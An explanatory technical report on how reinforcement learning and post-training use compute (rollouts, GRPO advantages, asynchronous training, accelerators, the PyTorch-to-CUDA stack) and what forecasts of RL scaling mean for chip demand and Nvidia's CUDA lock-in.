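# Reinforcement learning and post-training as sources of AI compute demand, and what they mean for chips and CUDA lock-in

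## How post-training uses compute, and what software runs it

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training covers all later training, and turns the model into a system that answers questions, writes code and operates other software. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that uses the most computing power. In RL, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that AI companies still spent little on RL compared with pretraining, and they expected billions of dollars more in RL spending to follow.

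Unlike in pretraining, in RL the model has to generate attempts, which are then scored. Much of the computing therefore goes into generating text, and scoring often means running ordinary programs on CPUs. This mix of work matters to the chip industry because Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, sells them together with CUDA, its proprietary platform of languages, compilers, libraries and tools. The new workload might give developers a reason to try other chips, but it might also lead them to write more software that runs well only on Nvidia's.

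### The stages of training

A freshly pretrained model, or base model, does little besides continue text. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in lists (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual remedy. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to assign a higher probability to each successive token of the response. The computation is the same as in pretraining, but shorter. The text exists in advance, and the chips run it forward through the model, then work backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight.

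Preference training teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and an RL algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the main model against those predicted scores. Generating and scoring these answers took extra compute even in early systems. For the largest version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, according to the overview *Large Language Models* (2026), which adds that these figures don't cover all of post-training. (A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day.) Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses less compute. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or an RL loop.

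In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the reference or a code patch passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers chose RLVR over RLHF because all their prompts allowed such a check. This avoided the need for a reward model, whose errors could overwhelm the training signal.

Most developers run these stages in sequence, though the sequences differ. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained the reasoning version of its open model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which two expert models each go through a short SFT phase followed by RL. The developers then merge them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and teacher models supply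 a target for every token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes using this kind of distillation between SFT and RL. It needs no grader, but the student still has to generate text, which is the part of RL that uses the most compute.

Generation also uses compute before any post-training run begins. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute used about 4.9 million GPU hours on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer to write synthetic examples for Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages and to filter prompts for its RL stage.

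### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL system has a generator, which runs the current model to produce attempts; an environment, the program in which the model acts and its result is checked; and a trainer, which updates the model's weights. In a coding task, for example, the prompt describes a bug but contains no solution. The generator produces a complete attempt, called a rollout. During the rollout, the model reasons, opens files, edits them and runs commands inside an isolated container, and the output of every command is added to its context before it continues. When the rollout ends, a grader runs the tests and returns a score, called the reward.

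The generator produces several rollouts for each prompt. In two of the test runs in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a batch held 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in all. The trainer uses the rewards to compute a gradient, updates the weights and sends them to the generator, which starts on the next batch. The old rollouts now come from an outdated model, so the system has to keep producing new ones, whereas a pretraining corpus stays valid however much the model changes.

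Some graders need much more compute than others. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues used a rule-based program that compares the answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, they ran test suites on Amazon's cloud functions, partly because testing a single program could take hundreds of megabytes of memory and they did not want the trainer to wait for the tests. For open-ended chat, they used another language model, with 32 billion parameters, to assign a score between 0 and 1, which adds another text-generation workload.

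The standard way to turn rewards into a training signal in open models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout only with the others for the same prompt. If rollout *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ +1.73 and each fail gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. The trainer applies that one number to every token of the rollout, making all the tokens of a passing attempt more likely and all those of a failing attempt less likely. Nothing in the score says which line of reasoning did the work. The same calculation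 for other results shows how the signal depends on the pass rate:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

When all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the trainer has nothing to reinforce. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that some versions of GRPO still produce a gradient from a separate term that holds the model close to its starting point, but this gradient carries no information about the task. The generator uses as much compute on the useless group as on a useful one. Verma ran into this problem with a search agent whose queries were all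 malformed. Every rollout failed the format check, so the reward stayed flat. RL began to work only after SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, with the reward function unchanged.

So developers try to keep tasks at the right difficulty. For its smaller reasoning model, the Olmo team generated eight rollouts per prompt in advance and discarded prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools during training and dropped groups of rollouts that all passed or all failed. Developers can also draw more rollouts per prompt, which makes a mixed result more likely but takes more compute. DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per prompt. Chen and colleagues say 8 or 16 is usual, with 64 for hard tasks such as writing GPU code.

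PPO estimates how good an attempt is with a second trained network, the critic or value model, which occupies memory on the accelerators. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it keeps two copies of the model in memory where PPO needs three, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. But GRPO usually draws many more samples per prompt, so it saves memory at the expense of more generation. GRPO has many variants. The Olmo team, for example, left out the division by the standard deviation. This gives +0.75 and −0.25 in the example above and magnifies lopsided groups less.

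### Writing tokens and training on them

The generator and the trainer run the same model over the same text but use a chip very differently. A language model produces tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before, and for every token the chip has to read all the weights in use from memory. For a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, producing one token means reading 64 gigabytes of weights and doing roughly 64 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition per weight. That is about one operation per byte, so a modern accelerator's arithmetic units are idle for most of the pass while the chip reads weights from memory.

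By the time a rollout reaches the trainer, all of its tokens exist, so the trainer can process 10,000 of them together in each layer and use every weight it fetches in 10,000 multiplications. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, training multiplies matrices by matrices and is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, while generating one token at a time multiplies a matrix by a vector and is limited by memory bandwidth. Reading a prompt, called prefill, resembles training in this respect because the prompt's tokens also exist in advance.

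A generator can recover much of the loss by working on many rollouts at once, so that they share each read of the weights. But each rollout has its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. The model rereads this cache for every token it writes, and the cache grows with the rollout's length. Long rollouts therefore shift the bottleneck from reading weights to reading caches. They also fill the memory that limits how many rollouts can run at once. In the Olmo 3 reasoning runs, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,000.

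Generation therefore takes up much of the time in an RL step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites published figures from about half to more than 90% for systems that alternate strictly between generating and training, with longer outputs at the upper end.

### Synchronous and asynchronous training

Synchronous RL alternates strictly between generation and training. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a large example in which the two took turns on the same chips, across 72 servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. At the start of each step, the system converted the latest weights into the format of its generation software, cleared the training data out of GPU memory and generated rollouts. When the last rollout ended, it reloaded the training data and trained the model. Every rollout in such a system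 comes from the model that the trainer is about to update, as the theory behind these algorithms assumes. However, one very long rollout can hold up the whole batch.

Asynchronous RL runs generation and training at the same time, normally on separate groups of chips. In the simplest version, the generator writes its second batch with the original weights while the trainer is still learning from the first. A more aggressive version, from *PipelineRL* (2025), sends new weights to the generator in the middle of a rollout. Generation pauses briefly for the update and then continues from the same token, so several successive versions of the model may write parts of one rollout. A new rollout starts whenever one finishes, so no chip has to wait for the slowest rollout in a batch.

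The drawback of this is policy staleness, the number of weight updates between the model version that produced a rollout and the one now being trained. If version 12 produced a rollout and the trainer has reached version 15, the staleness is three. Some of the behaviour that the trainer is correcting may already have changed, and large gaps can destabilise learning. Developers therefore set a limit and discard rollouts that exceed it. The limits vary widely. *Motif 3* (2026) allows one step, while Chen and colleagues allowed 16 in their runs on Prime Intellect's software. Many systems also reweight each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it. Motif 3 keeps that ratio between 0.2 and 5 so that a few tokens with extreme ratios cannot dominate an update.

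Updating weights mid-rollout has worked well in practice. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in about 15 days on an early version of their system, then repeated the run in 6 days, with similar results, after adding these updates and other improvements. They credit the weight updates with up to four times the throughput on the same hardware. But according to PipelineRL's own account, there should be little benefit where all answers to a prompt have the same length, and less where there are so few chips that each one is busy anyway.

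Using separate groups of chips for generation and training also makes it possible to use a different kind of chip for each, which pretraining hardly allows. One obstacle is the training–inference mismatch. Gholipour and colleagues point out that even with identical weights, the generator and the trainer can compute different probabilities for the same token because their numerical precision or low-level code differs.

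### The accelerators

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, above all matrix multiplication. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain a hundred or more small processors, each running many threads at once. Since 2017, Nvidia has added dedicated matrix units. The same GPU can train a model, serve it to users, render graphics or simulate the weather. AMD makes the main competing GPUs. It says programmers can write CUDA-style code in HIP, a layer of its ROCm software stack.

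Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium give up some of that generality. Both centre on a systolic array, a grid of simple multiply-and-add units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so each value fetched from memory gets used many times. Each company supplies its own compilers. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake. Huawei's Ascend chips fill a similar role in China and use Huawei's own software stack, CANN.

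Some chips are designed mainly to generate tokens quickly. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer and puts a lot of memory next to the arithmetic units. OpenAI uses Cerebras machines to serve models. Groq developed a chip for a similar purpose before Nvidia took over its team in a deal worth about $20 billion.

### From a line of Python to an Nvidia chip

Most AI developers write Python in a framework, usually PyTorch, rather than programming the chip directly. A line such as `C = torch.matmul(A, B)` multiplies two matrices on whatever device holds them. Several layers of software, together called the software stack, lie between that line and the hardware.

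The call first enters ATen, PyTorch's C++ library of mathematical operations. Its dispatcher selects an implementation based on the device, the number format and the layout of the data. It also determines whether to record the operation so that PyTorch can compute gradients later, which a trainer needs but a generator doesn't. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces a different operation along the same path on a CPU and finds that a call can pass through more than 20 C++ functions. Only the last few would change for an Nvidia GPU.

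For matrix multiplication, PyTorch calls a library from the chip's maker (cuBLAS on Nvidia, rocBLAS on AMD), according to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Matrix multiplication source code?*. The library contains many kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, and selects one that suits the size of the matrices. For simpler operations, such as setting negative numbers to zero, PyTorch launches a kernel of its own.

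A kernel must be compiled before it can run. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes how Nvidia's tools do this in two stages. The compiler translates C++ into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised Nvidia GPU, and then translates PTX into binary code for a real one. The binary code runs only on certain GPUs. For example, code built for compute capability 8.6 (Nvidia's numbering of its hardware generations) also runs on 8.9 but not on 9.0. A program that ships with its PTX can run on GPUs released after it was written, because the driver, the lowest layer of software, finishes the translation when the program loads. Old CUDA code can therefore run on new Nvidia GPUs, but not on other companies' chips.

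To start the kernel, PyTorch calls the CUDA runtime, which manages GPU memory and passes the request to the driver. According to Carmody's *PyTorch model(x) to GPU*, the driver packs the request into a block of binary commands, which the GPU executes.

PyTorch's own compiler, `torch.compile`, can also generate new kernels from a section of model code, merging operations that would otherwise access memory separately. The Olmo team used it for pretraining but still added custom kernels for attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) and for the model's output layer. Custom kernels like these, tuned to one maker's chips, are a good part of why it is hard to leave CUDA.

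### The extra software that RL needs

Pretraining can get by with one program that trains. RL needs at least two large programs and something to connect them.

The generator usually runs on a serving engine, the same kind of software that handles users' requests in a product. vLLM and SGLang are the common open-source choices. They pack many requests together, manage the KV caches and include their own optimised kernels. The trainer runs on a training engine that spreads a model over many chips, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM or PyTorch's FSDP, which divides the weights, gradients and optimiser data among the chips.

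An RL framework connects the training software to the generation software. *verl*, the open-source version of a research system called HybridFlow, works with FSDP or Megatron-LM for training and with vLLM or SGLang for generation. *slime*, which came out of Tsinghua University, connects Megatron to SGLang. Prime Intellect's Prime RL pairs FSDP with vLLM. Senghaas and colleagues describe its central orchestrator as a lightweight process on an ordinary CPU that collects rollouts, packs them into batches for the trainer and relays new weights to vLLM. Prime RL's trainer and its copy of vLLM arrange the weights of certain layers differently, so the system has to convert them during every transfer.

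The remaining component is the fleet of containers in which the model runs its commands and the grader runs its tests. Patel and AJ note that most environments run on CPU-only servers. This part of RL, like the orchestrator, therefore does not depend on CUDA. On Nvidia hardware, the serving engine and the training engine each depend on CUDA through their own sets of kernels, so a developer who wants to run the whole loop on another maker's chips has to find working replacements for both.

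## Will compute for reinforcement learning keep growing? The two main views

Forecasters disagree about how much more compute developers will put into RL, though they start from much the same facts. RL began as a tiny part of the cost of training. Test scores have since risen roughly with the logarithm of RL compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. The early increases were cheap because they started from almost nothing, but another may now mean buying several times as many chips. On the expansion view, developers will pay for it because they keep finding new tasks on which RL works. On the slowdown view, they will find it too expensive and will get further gains mostly by letting finished models reason for longer. Evidence has also emerged since November 2026 for a third possibility, in which developers move part of the budget back to pretraining.

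### The case for expansion

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 100,000 GPU hours of RL to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). That was equal to 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to its successor, o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

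OpenAI is the best example of the progress that came from RL spending. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that their 2025 forecast of rising RL spending was right. They say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. OpenAI's own measurements fit this account. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. He credits RL with much of the gain. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also thinks large-scale RL made models much more capable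 while hardly changing their loss.

Progress across the industry also sped up at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. The research group Epoch AI, in *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. But the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, broke the index down by company and found that OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with neither speeding up a second time. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's change was simply large-scale RL arriving later. If so, scaling up RL made each company faster once, and the index doesn't yet show that scaling it up further does so again. Keeping up the new pace may still take ever more RL compute.

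More RL also requires more tasks. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that sell environments for these tasks. A copy of a shopping or food delivery website, where a model can practise placing orders, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, the copies cost millions of dollars in total, which is small next to the cost of chips, and OpenAI can reuse them to train later models. Kourabi and Patel believed Anthropic was working with more than a dozen suppliers and was often a new supplier's first customer.

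Software can produce coding tasks in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of programming problems, started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. It kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests, had a language model write the installation steps, and ran every candidate in a container to check that some test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. A second method, SWE-smith, has a model insert bugs into working code, so one project can yield many tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

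It is less clear how far this extends beyond code. Companies hire doctors, lawyers and accountants to write tasks and grading criteria in their own fields, which is slow. If companies run out of good tasks before they run out of money, RL compute will stop growing even if more chips are available.

### What the scaling experiments found

Developers have long used small pretraining runs to predict the results of large ones. Khatri and colleagues tried to do the same for RL, using more than 400,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They fitted each run to an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

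*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)ᴮ)

*R* is the share of attempts at unseen problems that the model gets right after *C* GPU hours of RL, and *R*₀ is that share at the start. *A* is the ceiling, which the run approaches but never passes. *C*ₘ is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose a model starts at 0.20, with a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU hours and *B* equal to 1 (numbers chosen for illustration):

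| GPU hours of RL | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.236 | |
| 2,000 | 0.400 | +0.164 |
| 20,000 | 0.564 | +0.164 |
| 200,000 | 0.596 | +0.032 |

The tenfold increase after the third row adds only a fifth as much as the one before it. The first three rows form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so someone who had measured only those might expect the line to continue.

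Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each training batch had 48 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Every 100 steps, the team tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The longest run took 100,000 GPU hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. The fits left out roughly the first 1,500 hours, before the results followed a steady pattern.

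Training methods differed in their ceilings. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers, which reduces the training–inference mismatch, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates, also made a large difference. Other changes affected only the speed. For example, PipelineRL's mid-rollout weight updates reached about the same ceiling as the usual asynchronous method with less compute. A method that leads early can therefore fall behind later, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs may pick the wrong one for a long run.

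The study partly supports both views. A company is more likely to pay for a huge run if it can forecast the result, but every run in the study was also heading toward a ceiling. The curve describes one model training on one set of problems, whereas frontier developers change both as they go. The forecasts also reached only two or three times beyond the data. The larger model in the study had a higher ceiling, so using a larger model is one way past a flattening curve, but the experiments don't show how much new environments would help.

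*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how best to divide an RL budget, measured in total rollouts. That total is the number of problems per batch times the number of rollouts per problem times the number of weight updates. With 32 problems per batch, about a million rollouts allow 4,096 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, or 64 updates with 512 rollouts per problem. In experiments that used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easier problems, which the model solved 30% to 60% of the time before RL training, 512 remained the best choice even when the team tried 2,048. On hard problems, which it solved at most 6.25% of the time, the best number levelled off earlier.

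Extra rollouts made the model more consistent on easier problems and, on hard ones, produced the rare successes that training requires. This matters for chip demand because a growing budget should go partly into rollouts that can run in parallel. A developer can spread those over more chips, whereas each weight update has to wait for the one before. But a fixed model with a fixed set of problems can benefit from only a limited number of rollouts. Cheng and colleagues compare this to ordinary supervised learning, where a bigger model stops helping without more data.

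### The case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that RL gives poor returns on compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that he began with two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both show the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plots it against RL training compute, and the other against inference compute, which the finished model uses to reason before it answers. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both are logarithmic and appear to cover about a hundredfold range.

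Across that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. More RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. RL's slope is slightly more than half as steep, which Ord rounds to half. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference therefore takes 10,000 times as much RL, or about 4,300 times without the rounding. By the same rule, ten times as much RL gives the same gain as only about three times as much inference. Ord found this rule broadly consistent with o3's training curve and with comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5.

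These returns were good enough while RL was cheap. Ord's argument is that the price changes once RL costs about as much as pretraining, as simple arithmetic shows. Let pretraining take 100 units of compute and stay fixed:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

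If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 more units, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more for the same gain. A company can make the first few increases in this table by moving chips from other work, but it has to build data centres for the later ones.

Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. The developer pays for training once, but pays for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model. Having more users therefore lowers the training cost per user, but not the reasoning cost.

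Epoch AI accepts much of this in its reply. It agrees that RL unlocks harder tasks largely by letting models work for longer, and that extra inference is often a more efficient use of compute for tasks a model can already do. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure because Ord read the slopes from a few points on axes without numbers. It also argues that training methods have probably improved since o1, citing experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was such a small share of compute costs.

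The estimate is very sensitive to that slope. If RL's slope were twice as steep as in the o1 chart, a gain of 60 points would take about 66 times as much compute instead of thousands of times as much, and spending on RL would be about as worthwhile as spending on inference. So the 10,000-fold figure only weakly supports a forecast. The price argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the charts. A better method gives more points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, but that increase still costs far more once RL is the largest part of training.

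Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over the eight months. At a tenfold annual decline, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

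### Could pretraining regain its share?

Most of this debate took place while pretraining seemed to have stalled, at least at OpenAI. In November 2026, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that most other techniques only make use of it.

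The post measures loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 40% and 47% for the correct token.

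*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models, analyses the loss of 13 models on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Two straight lines fit the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate. Techkoll reports that METR estimates a four- to tenfold speed-up, depending on how one fits the trend.

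Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. This is strong evidence for the power of RL. Losses began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, which shows that pretraining can still improve quickly too.

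It may not keep improving at that rate. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. This would be a simpler explanation than a new trend. Kourabi and Patel had already reported in January that OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and they fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR found that these losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because Anthropic's pretraining had kept improving before then. The two companies used different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's test set is small and that its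 chart may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens, but he thinks such problems are unlikely to explain the chart's shape.

OpenAI's chart doesn't show compute, which is its biggest gap for judging chip demand. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against compute, since a developer can lower loss with more chips, better data or a better design. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han's small-scale study of public methods from 2019 to 2025, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), found that better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If OpenAI's recent gains came from similar sources, pretraining could improve a lot without taking a larger share of the chips.

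Better pretraining might not reduce spending on RL. RL gets no signal from problems the model never solves, and a stronger base model solves more of the hard ones, so it can make RL more worthwhile. In that case both budgets grow, and the share of each is a poor guide to total demand. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. So RL could keep growing even if pretraining stopped.

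Developers might agree to stop pretraining, or at least slow it. Pachocki proposes that they adopt common limits on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Lorica reports that Anthropic objects to such limits because they would give laboratories a reason to get more out of RL instead. This could increase demand for the chips that run RL.

### What this means for chip demand

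If the expansion view is right, the fastest growth in training will be in generators and environments. Developers will want accelerators with a lot of fast memory to generate tokens, and many ordinary CPUs to run the tasks. Demand for serving will also grow, since the resulting models can do longer jobs and use more tokens on each.

Chip sales could keep growing even if RL slowed. RL compute would then grow only about as fast as the total training budget, while developers bought chips to let finished models reason for longer. Serving models and generating rollouts are nearly the same work for a chip, so the type of computing needed would change little as demand shifted from training runs to customers' requests. The main risk to chipmakers on this view is that users won't pay for the extra reasoning. If the cost of a given task falls five- to tenfold a year, serving will need more chips only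 if people give models enough additional or harder work to outweigh the saving.

More RL can also reduce the compute needed for serving. By Ord's figures, a model with ten times as much RL needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. The developer in the table above could go from 100 units of RL to 1,000, which takes 900 more units of compute, or keep the existing model and let it use 3.2 times as many tokens. More RL takes less compute overall if lifetime serving, before any increase in tokens, would use more than about 420 units, or roughly four times the model's pretraining compute. For the next tenfold increase in RL, the threshold is about 42 times pretraining compute. These estimates assume that all users need the higher score, and many don't. Even so, a company with a very large number of users could have good reason to keep expanding RL despite returns as poor as Ord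 describes, while a small developer would do better to stop.

A return to pretraining would shift purchases towards large clusters of closely connected chips with high arithmetic speed. Bigger models would raise demand for compute in pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users, because every rollout and every answer would also take more compute. If developers relied on better data instead, they could improve models using the chips they already own.

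## Why CUDA may lock developers in, and why some expect its hold to weaken

Rising demand for accelerators helps Nvidia only if buyers keep choosing its chips, as most have so far. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre AI chips. Part of the reason may be lock-in, where customers stay with a supplier because switching is difficult or expensive, even when a rival's product is cheaper or better. According to Koh, a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia.

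RL could weaken CUDA's hold, because generating rollouts needs less specialised software than training does. But it could also strengthen that hold, because RL combines several large programs that change quickly, and managing them together is easier on a mature platform.

### How AI software settled on CUDA

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for other kinds of computing. In *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, Lattner (2025), who runs Modular, a company that sells an alternative to CUDA, credits CUDA's success to Nvidia's early decision to keep its GPUs compatible with one another across generations and price ranges. Gamers already owned large numbers of these GPUs, so a student could learn CUDA on a cheap desktop computer and later run the same program on an expensive data-centre chip. To maintain this compatibility, Nvidia accepted designs that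 wasted some power or money in particular uses.

In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, on two Nvidia gaming cards. Google released its TensorFlow framework in 2015, and Meta released PyTorch in 2016. Nvidia's engineers put great effort into the libraries beneath these frameworks, especially cuDNN, which supplies common neural-network operations. Lattner argues that Google and Meta were happy to leave that work to Nvidia because their best engineers had other priorities. As a result, researchers who wrote ordinary PyTorch came to depend on CUDA without writing any CUDA code.

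Demand for AI computing rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Small gains in efficiency became worth a lot of money, so companies began writing more code for particular Nvidia chips. Lattner cites FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel built only for Nvidia's Hopper generation, and DeepSeek's decision to program in PTX, Nvidia's assembly language.

By then, CUDA's users, libraries and trained engineers were each attracting more of the others. Researchers with a new method usually write it for the GPUs that most of their readers have. Companies with those GPUs can use the code immediately, while others have to wait for someone to port it. Students learn the tools that employers use, which gives employers another reason to prefer those tools. Lattner expected this cycle to strengthen Nvidia's position with each generation of chips.

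His own examples also point to a weakness in that argument. If the fastest kernels work only on Hopper, developers who stay with Nvidia still have to rewrite them for Blackwell, the next generation. Switching to another company's chip then adds work only to the extent that rewriting for it is harder than rewriting for Blackwell. Staying is still easier, because the engineers know the tools and most of their old CUDA code will run on the new GPU while they improve it.

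### What a developer has to replace

Hand-tuned kernels, such as those for attention, are the most obvious obstacle to leaving CUDA because they are so specific to a chip. For a rollout of 32,000 tokens, a simple attention program would compare every token with every other and fill a table of about a billion scores. At two bytes per score, the chip would have to write about 2 gigabytes to main memory and read it back for each attention head in each layer. FlashAttention kernels avoid storing the whole table by working through it in small blocks that fit in the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. The best block size depends on how much of that memory the chip has, and the fastest versions use instructions that other chips lack. Another company's accelerator can do the same mathematics, but a programmer has to plan the blocks and memory transfers again.

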